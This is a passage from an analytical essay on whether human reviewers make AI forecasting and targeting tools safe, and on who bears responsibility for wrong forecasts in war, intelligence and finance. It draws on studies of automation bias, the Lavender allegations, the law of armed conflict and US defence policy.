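The claim that a human in the loop makes a forecasting system safe rests on several premises, which its supporters often leave unstated:

1. The reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks.
2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones.
4. The reviewer is free to disagree.
5. Therefore, the reviewer will stop harmful errors, and the system is safe.

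Even a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time will still miss some errors. The number missed rises quickly when reviewers have only some of the information, time, skill and freedom they need to overrule the tool. Suppose a tool makes 100 seriously wrong forecasts. The reviewer has useful extra information about 50 of them and time to consider it for 40. She recognises 20 of those as wrong but feels free to overrule only 15, so she approves the other 85 wrong forecasts.

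Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give a different reason for keeping people involved. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, they argue that predictions of human behaviour deserve extra scrutiny, and that commanders must still exercise judgment because some uncertainty can't be removed. That uncertainty is a good reason for a person to decide which risks are worth taking, but it also limits her own forecasts, so it doesn't show that she can improve the tool's probability estimate.

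### Independent information and the Michigan study

A reviewer who has read only what the tool has read may have little to add. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint led from the University of Michigan, compared people and language models that had been given the same information. They all read anonymous summaries, of about 500 words, of 30 American technology ventures that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, and had to predict which would raise the most. The fundraising was still under way, so no model could have known the results.

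The models compared every pair of ventures in both orders, and 346 managers each judged three pairs. Each group's comparisons were combined into a full ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 ventures on camera, without AI or a search engine. The table gives the correlation between each predicted ranking and the final ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
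|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |

Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's produced a less accurate ranking than the model's alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds human judgment to a more accurate machine and gets a worse result.

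A standard formula helps explain why. If two forecasters' scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and r₁₂ with each other, then the correlation of their equally weighted average with the outcome is

$$r = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r_{12}}}$$

The correlations between the investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. With a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, the same as the reported result. With a correlation of 0.2, it would have given 0.77, better than the model alone. (The formula is only approximate for rankings.) A human who is less accurate than the tool can therefore still improve the forecast if her judgment differs enough from the tool's. Her judgment is more likely to differ if she has met the founders or used the product, but the study's design ruled out both.

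The study is weaker evidence against human review than it may seem. The researchers averaged rankings that people and models had made separately, so nobody reviewed the model's output. A reviewer who changed only one obviously mistaken ranking might have helped. The study included only three investors, and the gap between the best one and Gemini could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified Gemini as the best of 20 models only after seeing the outcomes, so the optimizer's curse probably inflated its score of 0.74. A fund choosing a model in advance could have picked one of the Claude models, which ranked near the bottom of the AI systems.

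The correlation also gives equal weight to every venture, while an investor cares most about the few that succeed. The managers' combined top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much, even though that investor's overall ranking was better.

### Time and effort

If a tool updates 500 forecasts every morning and two analysts divide them up, with eight hours each for the review, they have less than two minutes per forecast. They can check for obvious mistakes, such as a wrong country or deadline, but don't have time to look for evidence the tool overlooked.

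Organisations buy these tools to save labour, which creates pressure to spend less time on review. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps find military targets, matched a targeting operation from the Iraq War with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The army could not have saved so much labour if people had examined every target as thoroughly as before. Forecasting tools create the same pressure, so a ministry that expects them to reduce its staff should also expect less thorough review.

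Reviewers may not use the time they do have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An analyst who has to write two pages justifying every change to a forecast will probably make fewer changes, whatever she thinks of the forecasts.

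### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how well people separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On a difficult task called RAVEN, people without help were right 24.6% of the time. AI predictions raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%, so relying on the AI was mostly sensible. But people were much better at accepting its right answers than at recovering from its wrong ones.

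| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| The AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

People who saw probabilities caught more errors than those who saw explanations, but they also rejected more right answers. The better display therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If these rates of catching errors and rejecting right answers stayed the same, an AI that was right 60% of the time would lead to correct decisions 60% of the time with probabilities and 57% with explanations. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 72% and 77%. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overlook the correct forecasts they reject.

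Forecasts are probably harder to review than these tasks, because the right answer doesn't yet exist. The reviewer has to judge the tool's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the forecast. In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Checking a forecast usually isn't much easier, because deciding whether the stated reasons justify a probability of 20% rather than 35% is almost as hard as making the forecast.

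A very good tool can also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 good forecasts in a row has had little practice at spotting mistakes.

### When overriding a forecast helps

Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no calls and 80 are right. A reviewer overrides 20 of them. Each override of a wrong call adds a right answer, and each override of a right call removes one. If she overrides n calls, of which w were wrong, the number of right answers changes by

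$$w - (n - w) = 2w - n$$

This is positive only if w is more than half of n.

| Overridden calls that were wrong | Right calls after review |
|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 68 |
| 10 of 20 | 80 |
| 14 of 20 | 88 |

Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no calls. A reviewer who reversed 20 of them at random would correct about four errors but introduce about 16, reducing accuracy to 68%. To break even, she has to choose calls that are two and a half times as likely to be wrong as the average. She needs stronger reasons to reverse the calls of a more accurate tool. If the tool were right 95% of the time, the calls she reversed would have to be ten times as likely to be wrong as the average.

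Reviewers can improve a forecast more easily by adjusting its probability than by overriding a yes-or-no call. If a reviewer raises a forecast from 10% to 30%, the expected Brier score improves as long as the true probability is above the midpoint, 20%. Changing a no to a yes is equivalent to moving the forecast from 0% to 100%, so it helps only if the true probability is above 50%. This is a good reason to let reviewers adjust probabilities instead of asking them to approve or reject a forecast.

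When a missed attack costs far more than a false alarm, overriding forecasts can be worthwhile even if most of the overridden forecasts were right. Suppose an officer overrides 20 forecasts of "no attack", spends $20,000 on reinforcements each time, and prevents one attack that would have cost $1 million. She introduces 19 errors and corrects one, which lowers accuracy, but she saves a net $600,000.

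### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer may know that a forecast is wrong and still approve it. If she overrides the tool's warning and an attack follows, she will have to explain why. If she follows the tool and it is wrong, she can say that she used the approved system. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues has also found that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so leaving the tool's number alone may feel safer than changing it.

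Orders can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures might instruct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. The mistake would then lie with the leaders who wrote the procedures, and training against automation bias would not correct it. A client can find out whether reviewers are free to change forecasts by looking at how often they do so and what happens to them when a change turns out badly. If they have approved all of the last 1,000 forecasts, either the tool is extremely accurate or the review is a formality.

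### A forecast that changed little

Officials can also obtain a good forecast and do almost nothing differently. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, describes such a case at the US State Department. Those forecasts came from human superforecasters, but officials could respond to an AI forecast in the same way.

In May 2015 Colombia stopped spraying coca crops from the air, citing a possible cancer risk from the herbicide. The State Department's anti-narcotics bureau had supported the spraying and now had to decide how much to spend on destroying the crops by hand. If it spent heavily and Colombia resumed spraying, it might lack the money to support the spraying. CNAS and the bureau asked Good Judgment's superforecasters to estimate the chance that Colombia would allow spraying again before President Juan Manuel Santos's term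 ended in August 2018.

The superforecasters thought this unlikely, and so did the bureau, which was already putting its resources into manual methods. Richard Glenn, who directed the bureau's programmes in the region, told CNAS that the forecasts were useful but had a limited effect because they agreed with the bureau's view. He said that a high or rising probability would have mattered more, and that the bureau would probably have cut or shortened its manual programmes.

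The officials had no reason to change course, so this is not an example of algorithm aversion. The forecast could still have been worth buying, since nobody knew beforehand that it would match their view. But Glenn's account of what the bureau would have done is hypothetical, and an official who dislikes a forecast can always find reasons to doubt it.

The bureau also had trouble turning a probability into a decision. It could add up the cost of each option, but it struggled to put a value on less cocaine or on avoiding an awkward meeting with Congress. CNAS recommends helping officials make this kind of decision. One simple way would be to agree on a threshold before anyone sees the forecast. For example, the bureau could have decided to sign only one-year contracts if the chance of renewed spraying rose above 30%. If the forecast then reached 40% and the bureau still signed a longer contract,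 its managers would at least have to explain why.

### Remedies

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own estimate before they see the tool's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, studies have found that this reduces over-reliance. But everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered first, and some still switched to wrong advice. Answering first may also lead reviewers to reject correct advice, since people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. The cadets also answered first, and they rejected most of the AI's correct advice.

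The greater benefit of writing down a first estimate may be the record it leaves. An organisation can keep the analyst's first estimate, the tool's forecast and the final forecast, and score all three when the outcomes are known. Suppose that over 300 questions, with lower scores being better, the analysts score 0.20 on their own, the tool scores 0.15 and the final forecasts score 0.17. The analysts are making the tool's forecasts worse and should change them less often. If the final forecasts score 0.13 instead, the analysts are improving them and the review is worth the effort. Wars and other rare events provide too few outcomes for this comparison, so the organisation will have to judge the analysts' reasons.

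Those reasons are easier to judge if analysts have to name the information the tool lacked. "The artillery report arrived after the forecast" is a good reason to raise a probability, while "this feels too low" usually isn't. If secrecy rules allow it, the analyst can add the report and run the tool again, which also helps avoid counting the same fact twice.

Another option is to bring in a second person when the first disagrees with the tool. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a way of combining human and AI judgments, using data that include 21,302 forecasts by 500 people. How much a tie-breaker helps depends on how accurate the people are. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time, each person is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. Letting the second person settle disagreements then produces the right answer about 76% of the time, slightly better than the tool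 alone. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the combined accuracy falls to 72%. The second opinion helps even less if both people have read the same misleading briefing.

Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. The cadets had more training in AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, but the two groups also differed in other ways. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a one-hour introduction might increase reliance without improving judgment. Practice on past forecasts, with the outcomes revealed afterwards, would probably be more useful than a lecture on how language models work.

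None of this does much to catch errors of omission, because reviewers usually look only at what the tool has flagged. Random checks are not very effective either. In the earlier example, the tool monitored 100 districts for 100 weeks and raised no alarm in 9,415 district-weeks, only ten of which had an attack. A team that examined 500 of these at random would find about 0.5 missed attacks on average. The team would do better to have local staff list the districts that worry them without seeing the tool's alarms, and then investigate every district that appears on their list but not on the tool's.

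## Who is responsible for a wrong forecast in war and intelligence

When a reviewer approves a wrong forecast and people die, an investigator has to find out whether anyone made a mistake before assigning blame. The fall of the Iranian regime, for example, would not show that RAND's 20% forecast was negligent, or that a minister was negligent to rely on it.

### Judging the result or the decision

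Suppose an army has 50 outposts, and each has a 2% chance of being attacked by rebels in a given week. Reinforcing an outpost is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, so all 50 commanders rightly leave their garrisons as they are. On average, rebels attack one outpost a week. If the army punished every commander whose outpost was attacked, it would punish about one person a week for a correct decision, and the other commanders would soon demand reinforcements they didn't need.

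Outcome accountability holds people responsible for results, while process accountability holds them responsible for how they decided, including what evidence they looked for and whether they knew the tool's record. A commander who saves fuel by ignoring a well-tested tool's warning of a 30% chance of attack has decided badly, but seven times out of ten no attack will follow and nobody will notice the bad decision.

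Results still tell an investigator something. Suppose one commander in ten is careless, and a careless commander loses his outpost in 4% of weeks, compared with 2% for a careful one. When an outpost falls, the chance that its commander was careless rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.04}{0.1 \times 0.04 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 18\%$$

That is a good reason to open an inquiry, but far too little to convict anyone.

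The people who run the inquiry will know the outcome, which makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated the same decision by a doctor to operate lower when they read that the patient had died. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that people predict poorly but are very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

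Process accountability has a weakness too, because staff can follow every step of a procedure and still forecast badly. In a ten-month tournament, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning, but the reasoning group was better at sharing what it knew. An agency that makes hundreds of short-term forecasts should therefore score them and hold forecasters accountable for the results. When it makes a single forecast of war, it can only examine how people reached that forecast.

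Israel had to decide who was responsible for a wrong forecast after Egypt and Syria attacked it on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had put the probability of war as low. The Agranat Commission, which investigated, found that intelligence officers had assumed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They then explained away the troops massing on both borders. In April 1974 the commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence and the army's chief of staff, but it cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, and her defence minister. Many Israelis thought it had been too lenient with the politicians, and Meir resigned within two weeks.

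### The responsibility gap

The Israeli officers held the mistaken assumption themselves. With a machine that learns from data, it's possible that nobody did.

Suppose an AI forecasting tool gives a 90% chance that a convoy will attack a border town. A commander orders an air strike, and the trucks turn out to have carried traders who were driving at night to avoid the heat. The tool had learned from past cases that trucks travelling at night without lights usually belong to rebels. The engineers did not write that rule, and the officers did not know that the forecast depended on it.

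People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is unfair when the machine learns, because a person can fairly bear responsibility only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so neither its maker nor its operator meets these conditions. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

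Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer can't foresee everything such a weapon will do, and may have warned the buyer about this. The commanding officer sends it into battle but doesn't choose its targets. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

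People can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will harm, as a drunk driver is. Nobody knew that the tool would misjudge this particular convoy, but whoever approved air strikes at 90% accepted that, even with a well-calibrated tool, about one strike in ten would hit a convoy that posed no such threat, and is responsible for that choice. If nobody tested the tool, the mistake was using it untested.

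The case is harder if the developer tested the tool thoroughly on local convoys and the traders began to drive at night only last week. No reasonable test would have revealed the problem, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for the first strike. An experienced scout could have made the same mistake, and most people would call that an accident, so this part of the responsibility gap existed long before AI. The tool changes the scale of the error, because it could misjudge every night convoy in the country on the same day, while a scout misjudges one at a time. Someone therefore has a duty to watch for a pattern, and after the first few wrong strikes the army can no longer say that it didn't know about the problem.

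The claim about control fits the autonomous weapons Sparrow discusses better than it fits forecasting tools, which can't fire. People bought the tool, decided which probability would justify a strike, and gave the order. Someone who defends the responsibility gap could answer that an officer who has two minutes per forecast and is ordered to trust the tool has only nominal control. That is a strong reason to excuse the officer, but not whoever set her time limit.

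Hardly anyone disputes that today's machines can't bear responsibility. A developer can retrain or withdraw a tool to prevent later errors, but this holds nobody to account for earlier ones.

With forecasting tools, then, somebody probably deserves blame more often than Matthias's argument suggests, but that person may be hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to give the explanation people expect when something goes wrong.

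Besides blame, the traders' families might want an explanation, compensation, or a promise that someone will stop it happening again. A government can offer all of these without finding anyone guilty. In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), excerpted in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, law professor Ashley Deeks gives the example of Volvo, which has accepted responsibility in advance for accidents its self-driving cars cause. A defence ministry could make a similar promise to victims of AI-assisted strikes. But taxpayers would bear the cost, so the promise alone would give a careless officer little reason to take more care.

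### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to an error, the blame often falls on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash on pilot error alone leaves out the role of automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

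The same could easily happen to an officer who reviews forecasts. Suppose she has to approve 240 of them in an eight-hour shift. One gives a 3% chance of an attack on a base. The number is far too low because the software stopped receiving reports from the base's province a week ago. She approves it, and an attack kills 12 soldiers. An investigator would find her name and the time of her approval in the log, but would learn about the missing reports only by checking for them.

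Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, told the June conference that she wants predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision, and a human to be responsible before anyone carries the decision out. That is sensible if the person has real power to decide, but otherwise the rule mostly provides someone to blame. An inquiry could check by giving ten other officers the same forecast and the same two minutes to decide. If nine approve it, dismissing the first officer will not prevent the next failure. She was probably careless, however, if nine notice that the newest report is a week old.

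### Lavender

The most detailed public allegations about a system of this kind concern Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the software gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (Abraham, 2024).

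Lavender classifies people and does not forecast events. A man either belongs to Hamas or doesn't when the software scores him, so an army can in principle find out before it attacks him, whereas nobody can check a forecast of an attack until the deadline has passed. But the same questions about responsibility apply to both kinds of tool, because each outputs a number, someone sets a threshold, and an officer approves the result.

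Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, according to the Guardian's figures in Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), Abraham reports that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. Abraham also reports that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

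In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also reports the army's position that the data are only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The officers' and the army's accounts could both be partly true, since the rules could require an independent examination and officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the officers are anonymous and the records are secret.

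If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not meet the army's own definition of a militant. The number killed by mistake is unknown because the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that a target is a man catches few errors. If ten of every 100 people on the list were there by mistake and two of those ten were women, the check would leave eight mistakes among 98 men.

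The average error rate also understates how uncertain the weakest cases were. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose a high bar would have produced 10,000 targets, with 4% of them wrong. Lowering it until there were 37,000 targets with an average error of 10% would add 27,000 people, 3,300 of them (about 12%) by mistake, and the error rate would be higher still near the bar. Whoever lowered the bar could not justify the additional strikes by citing the 10% average.

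Abraham also describes a prediction in the ordinary sense, of how many civilians would be in a house when a bomb hit it. If the army thought that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software counted a house with ten usual residents as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so half of the houses might be empty while the rest still held ten people each. According to The Conversation, a system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a target came home. The army would then mostly have struck houses whose families had stayed, and the prediction would have been about half the true number. The error would have varied, since some men may have returned alone to empty houses. An analyst could have found this mistake by asking which houses the army was going to bomb.

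### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought, does not mention forecasts or algorithms, but much of it concerns decisions under uncertainty. The main text on attacks is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution, which requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol treats that person as one. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but both accept that customary law obliges them to take feasible precautions.

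What is feasible depends on the circumstances. An officer may have only 20 seconds to review a target when a rocket crew is about to fire. A 20-second review is much harder to defend when the target is a man asleep at home, whom the army could have watched for another day. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 minutes each would have taken 60 officers 26 shifts, which is a lot of work, but a large army could have done it. The duty applies to everyone who plans an attack, so it covers whoever set the threshold and whoever decided how long reviews would take, as well as the officer who approved the strike.

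A related rule forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. If a commander expects three civilian deaths and 20 civilians die, his legal responsibility depends on what he could reasonably have expected from the information he had, not on the result alone.

The best-known precedent on responsibility for a wrong forecast is the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic. In the autumn of 1944 he had his troops destroy homes and villages across Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected the Soviet army to pursue him, which it did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later acquitted him on this charge but convicted him of other crimes. The judges thought he may well have been wrong that the destruction was necessary, but that the situation as he saw it could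 have led him honestly to that conclusion.

An honest belief in an untested tool would be a poor defence today. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. A tool's error rate is part of that information, so a commander who ignored it, or didn't ask for it when he easily could have, can't claim to have acted reasonably.

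Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a person, so a software error does not count. If a lieutenant makes every feasible check and still approves a strike on the wrong house, she has committed no crime, so her commander is not liable under the doctrine. If he knows that his officers approve strikes on civilians without checking, he may be liable for what they do. He is always liable for his own criminal orders. A state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty.

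Responsibility is harder to assign when time passes between approval and attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones hunt them one by one, breaking the law. It is unclear whether the commander is responsible for those attacks. Responsibility is similarly unclear if an officer approves a strike at noon because of a forecast, the tool lowers the probability at one o'clock, and the bomb falls at two. An army could avoid this by giving each approval an expiry time and sending updated forecasts to the person who can still cancel the strike.

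### From the developer to the commander

The people involved in an AI-assisted attack make different decisions, so they can be at fault for different things.

| Person | Main decision | At fault if he or she |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What data to use and what to test | hid known errors, or never tested the tool for its intended use |
| Threshold-setter | How many mistakes to accept | lowered the bar to get more targets, or looked only at the average error |
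| Approving officer | Whether this attack goes ahead | ignored evidence that there was time to examine |
| Commander | How people use the tool, and when to stop | knew, or should have known, that the reviews were a formality |

One officer told Abraham that the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the software learned to give high scores to people who resembled civil servants, and the developers share responsibility for those errors unless they warned the army. An officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds could have asked for more time or refused. But if the allegations are true, the commanders who approved the lists in bulk bear the most responsibility, because they knew the error rate and no one else in the chain could have changed both the threshold and the length of the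 reviews.

Responsibility is divided similarly in intelligence, where an analyst usually reports the tool's forecast to the person who decides. Suppose a ministry has agreed to evacuate an embassy if the risk of an attack is above 2%. The analyst reports 3%, the minister does nothing, and gunmen storm the building. The minister is at fault because she didn't follow the ministry's rule. Suppose instead that the analyst reports 1%, but according to the tool's record, events it puts at 1% happen 6% of the time. Then the analyst should have corrected the number, and the minister followed the rule. If nobody had kept a record, the head of the agency is responsible for that.

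Assigning these duties before anything goes wrong makes it harder to shift the blame afterwards. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, bases its rules for autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. An army could apply the same principles to a forecasting tool by recording who certified it and for which questions, who may act on its forecasts, what they may not use it for, and who answers for the result. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published draft procedures for individual units that use AI in targeting, because the army's formal doctrine is not yet up to date.

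### What US policy covers

The main American policy in this area, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, these categories depend on the operator's role in selecting targets, so a very sophisticated weapon can still count as semi-autonomous.

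Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, this phrase has no agreed definition, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. This requirement has not been much of an obstacle. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had needed the review by 2019, and officials can waive most of it for urgent military needs. A section of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notifying Congress of such waivers.

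The directive probably doesn't cover an AI forecasting tool that only gives advice. Software that shows an analyst a 20% chance of a coup is not part of a weapon system. Software like Lavender is a less clear case, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or rank possible targets for an operator. The directive covers these functions if they are part of the weapon, but it is doubtful that it covers a separate program that sends a list of targets to headquarters.

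CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, argues that this distinction is out of date. Officials read the directive as a policy on drones and munitions, although the software that commands these weapons can now choose targets too. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Even that definition would exclude most forecasting tools, because a person still decides what to do. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive applies to AI that proposes courses of action to a commander. The question is urgent because the Pentagon made its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme in March 2026.

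Other changes in 2026 mostly favoured faster adoption. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no update appears to be public as of early December.

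Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies also "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. CSIS reads this as placing accountability at every level of command, but the passage doesn't mention a strike on the wrong house or a missed attack. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so a victim could not sue under it.

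Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) regards the memorandum as part of a more cautious approach. But the memorandum may have loosened the rules for advisory tools, because it cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance. That guidance barred agencies from giving policymakers intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a sufficient warning, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Trump's memorandum ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and a classified annex. These could restore such limits, and the new policy matters more for forecasting tools than the directive on weapons does.

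Congress may add its own rules. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Liang. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each target, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would make it much easier to find out who made a mistake. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*), so none of this is law yet.

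Military AI projects also do not always follow existing guidance. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, which include monitoring systems after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten AI projects, some at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not follow the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are. But if nobody monitors a tool, there will be no record with which to check its calibration or show that a commander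 should have known about its errors.

### How secrecy limits courts and legislatures

Deeks argues that AI will produce "double unaccountability" in national security. Secrecy already makes it hard to learn what the government did and who did it. When a drone strike kills civilians, for example, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. AI also makes it hard to find out which of many people caused the software's error. Even government lawyers, who can question an official about her reasons, may be unable to find out what data a contractor used or which factors an algorithm weighed.

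Courts rarely help settle who is responsible for a wrong forecast in war. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. US officials believed it had links to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons, which its owner denied. He sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the intelligence was right, holding that courts can't review whether the president was justified in attacking a foreign target. If an AI forecast led to the same mistake, the owner would have to get past that rule before any court examined the tool.

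Legislators can see some secret material, but they depend on officials to provide it. In September 2026 senators from both parties complained about a classified briefing on defence strategy that the law required, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the Pentagon had not given them a report it owed them, although another Republican was satisfied. The briefing was not about AI, but Deeks thinks technical programmes are still harder to oversee, because Congress has long struggled to understand them even when it has access.

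The Pentagon says little in public about particular systems. It told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any specific weapon under Directive 3000.09. Private contractors add another barrier, since America's freedom of information law does not apply to them. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September 2026 to ask about the Pentagon's own possibly faulty AI-assisted operations.

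Some of this secrecy is necessary. An enemy who knew which signs the tool looks for, and that the army acts on forecasts above 30%, could try to keep the forecast for each attack just below that threshold. But a legislature can check a tool without publishing such details. Inspectors with security clearance could compare 500 past forecasts with what happened, and record how long officers spent on each forecast and how often they changed one. They could then give the committee the totals without revealing sources or targets.

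## Who is responsible for a wrong forecast in finance

Finance is less secret than war. Regulators can demand a firm's code and emails, and they often publish what they find. The harm from a wrong forecast is also easier to repair, because a firm can repay the people who lost money. But most forecasts that lose money lead to neither punishment nor repayment, because an honest mistake is not usually an offence.

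### Honest mistakes and offences

In finance, as in war, a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. A fund manager who makes 12 equal even-money bets a year, each with a 55% chance of winning, will lose money in about one year in four.

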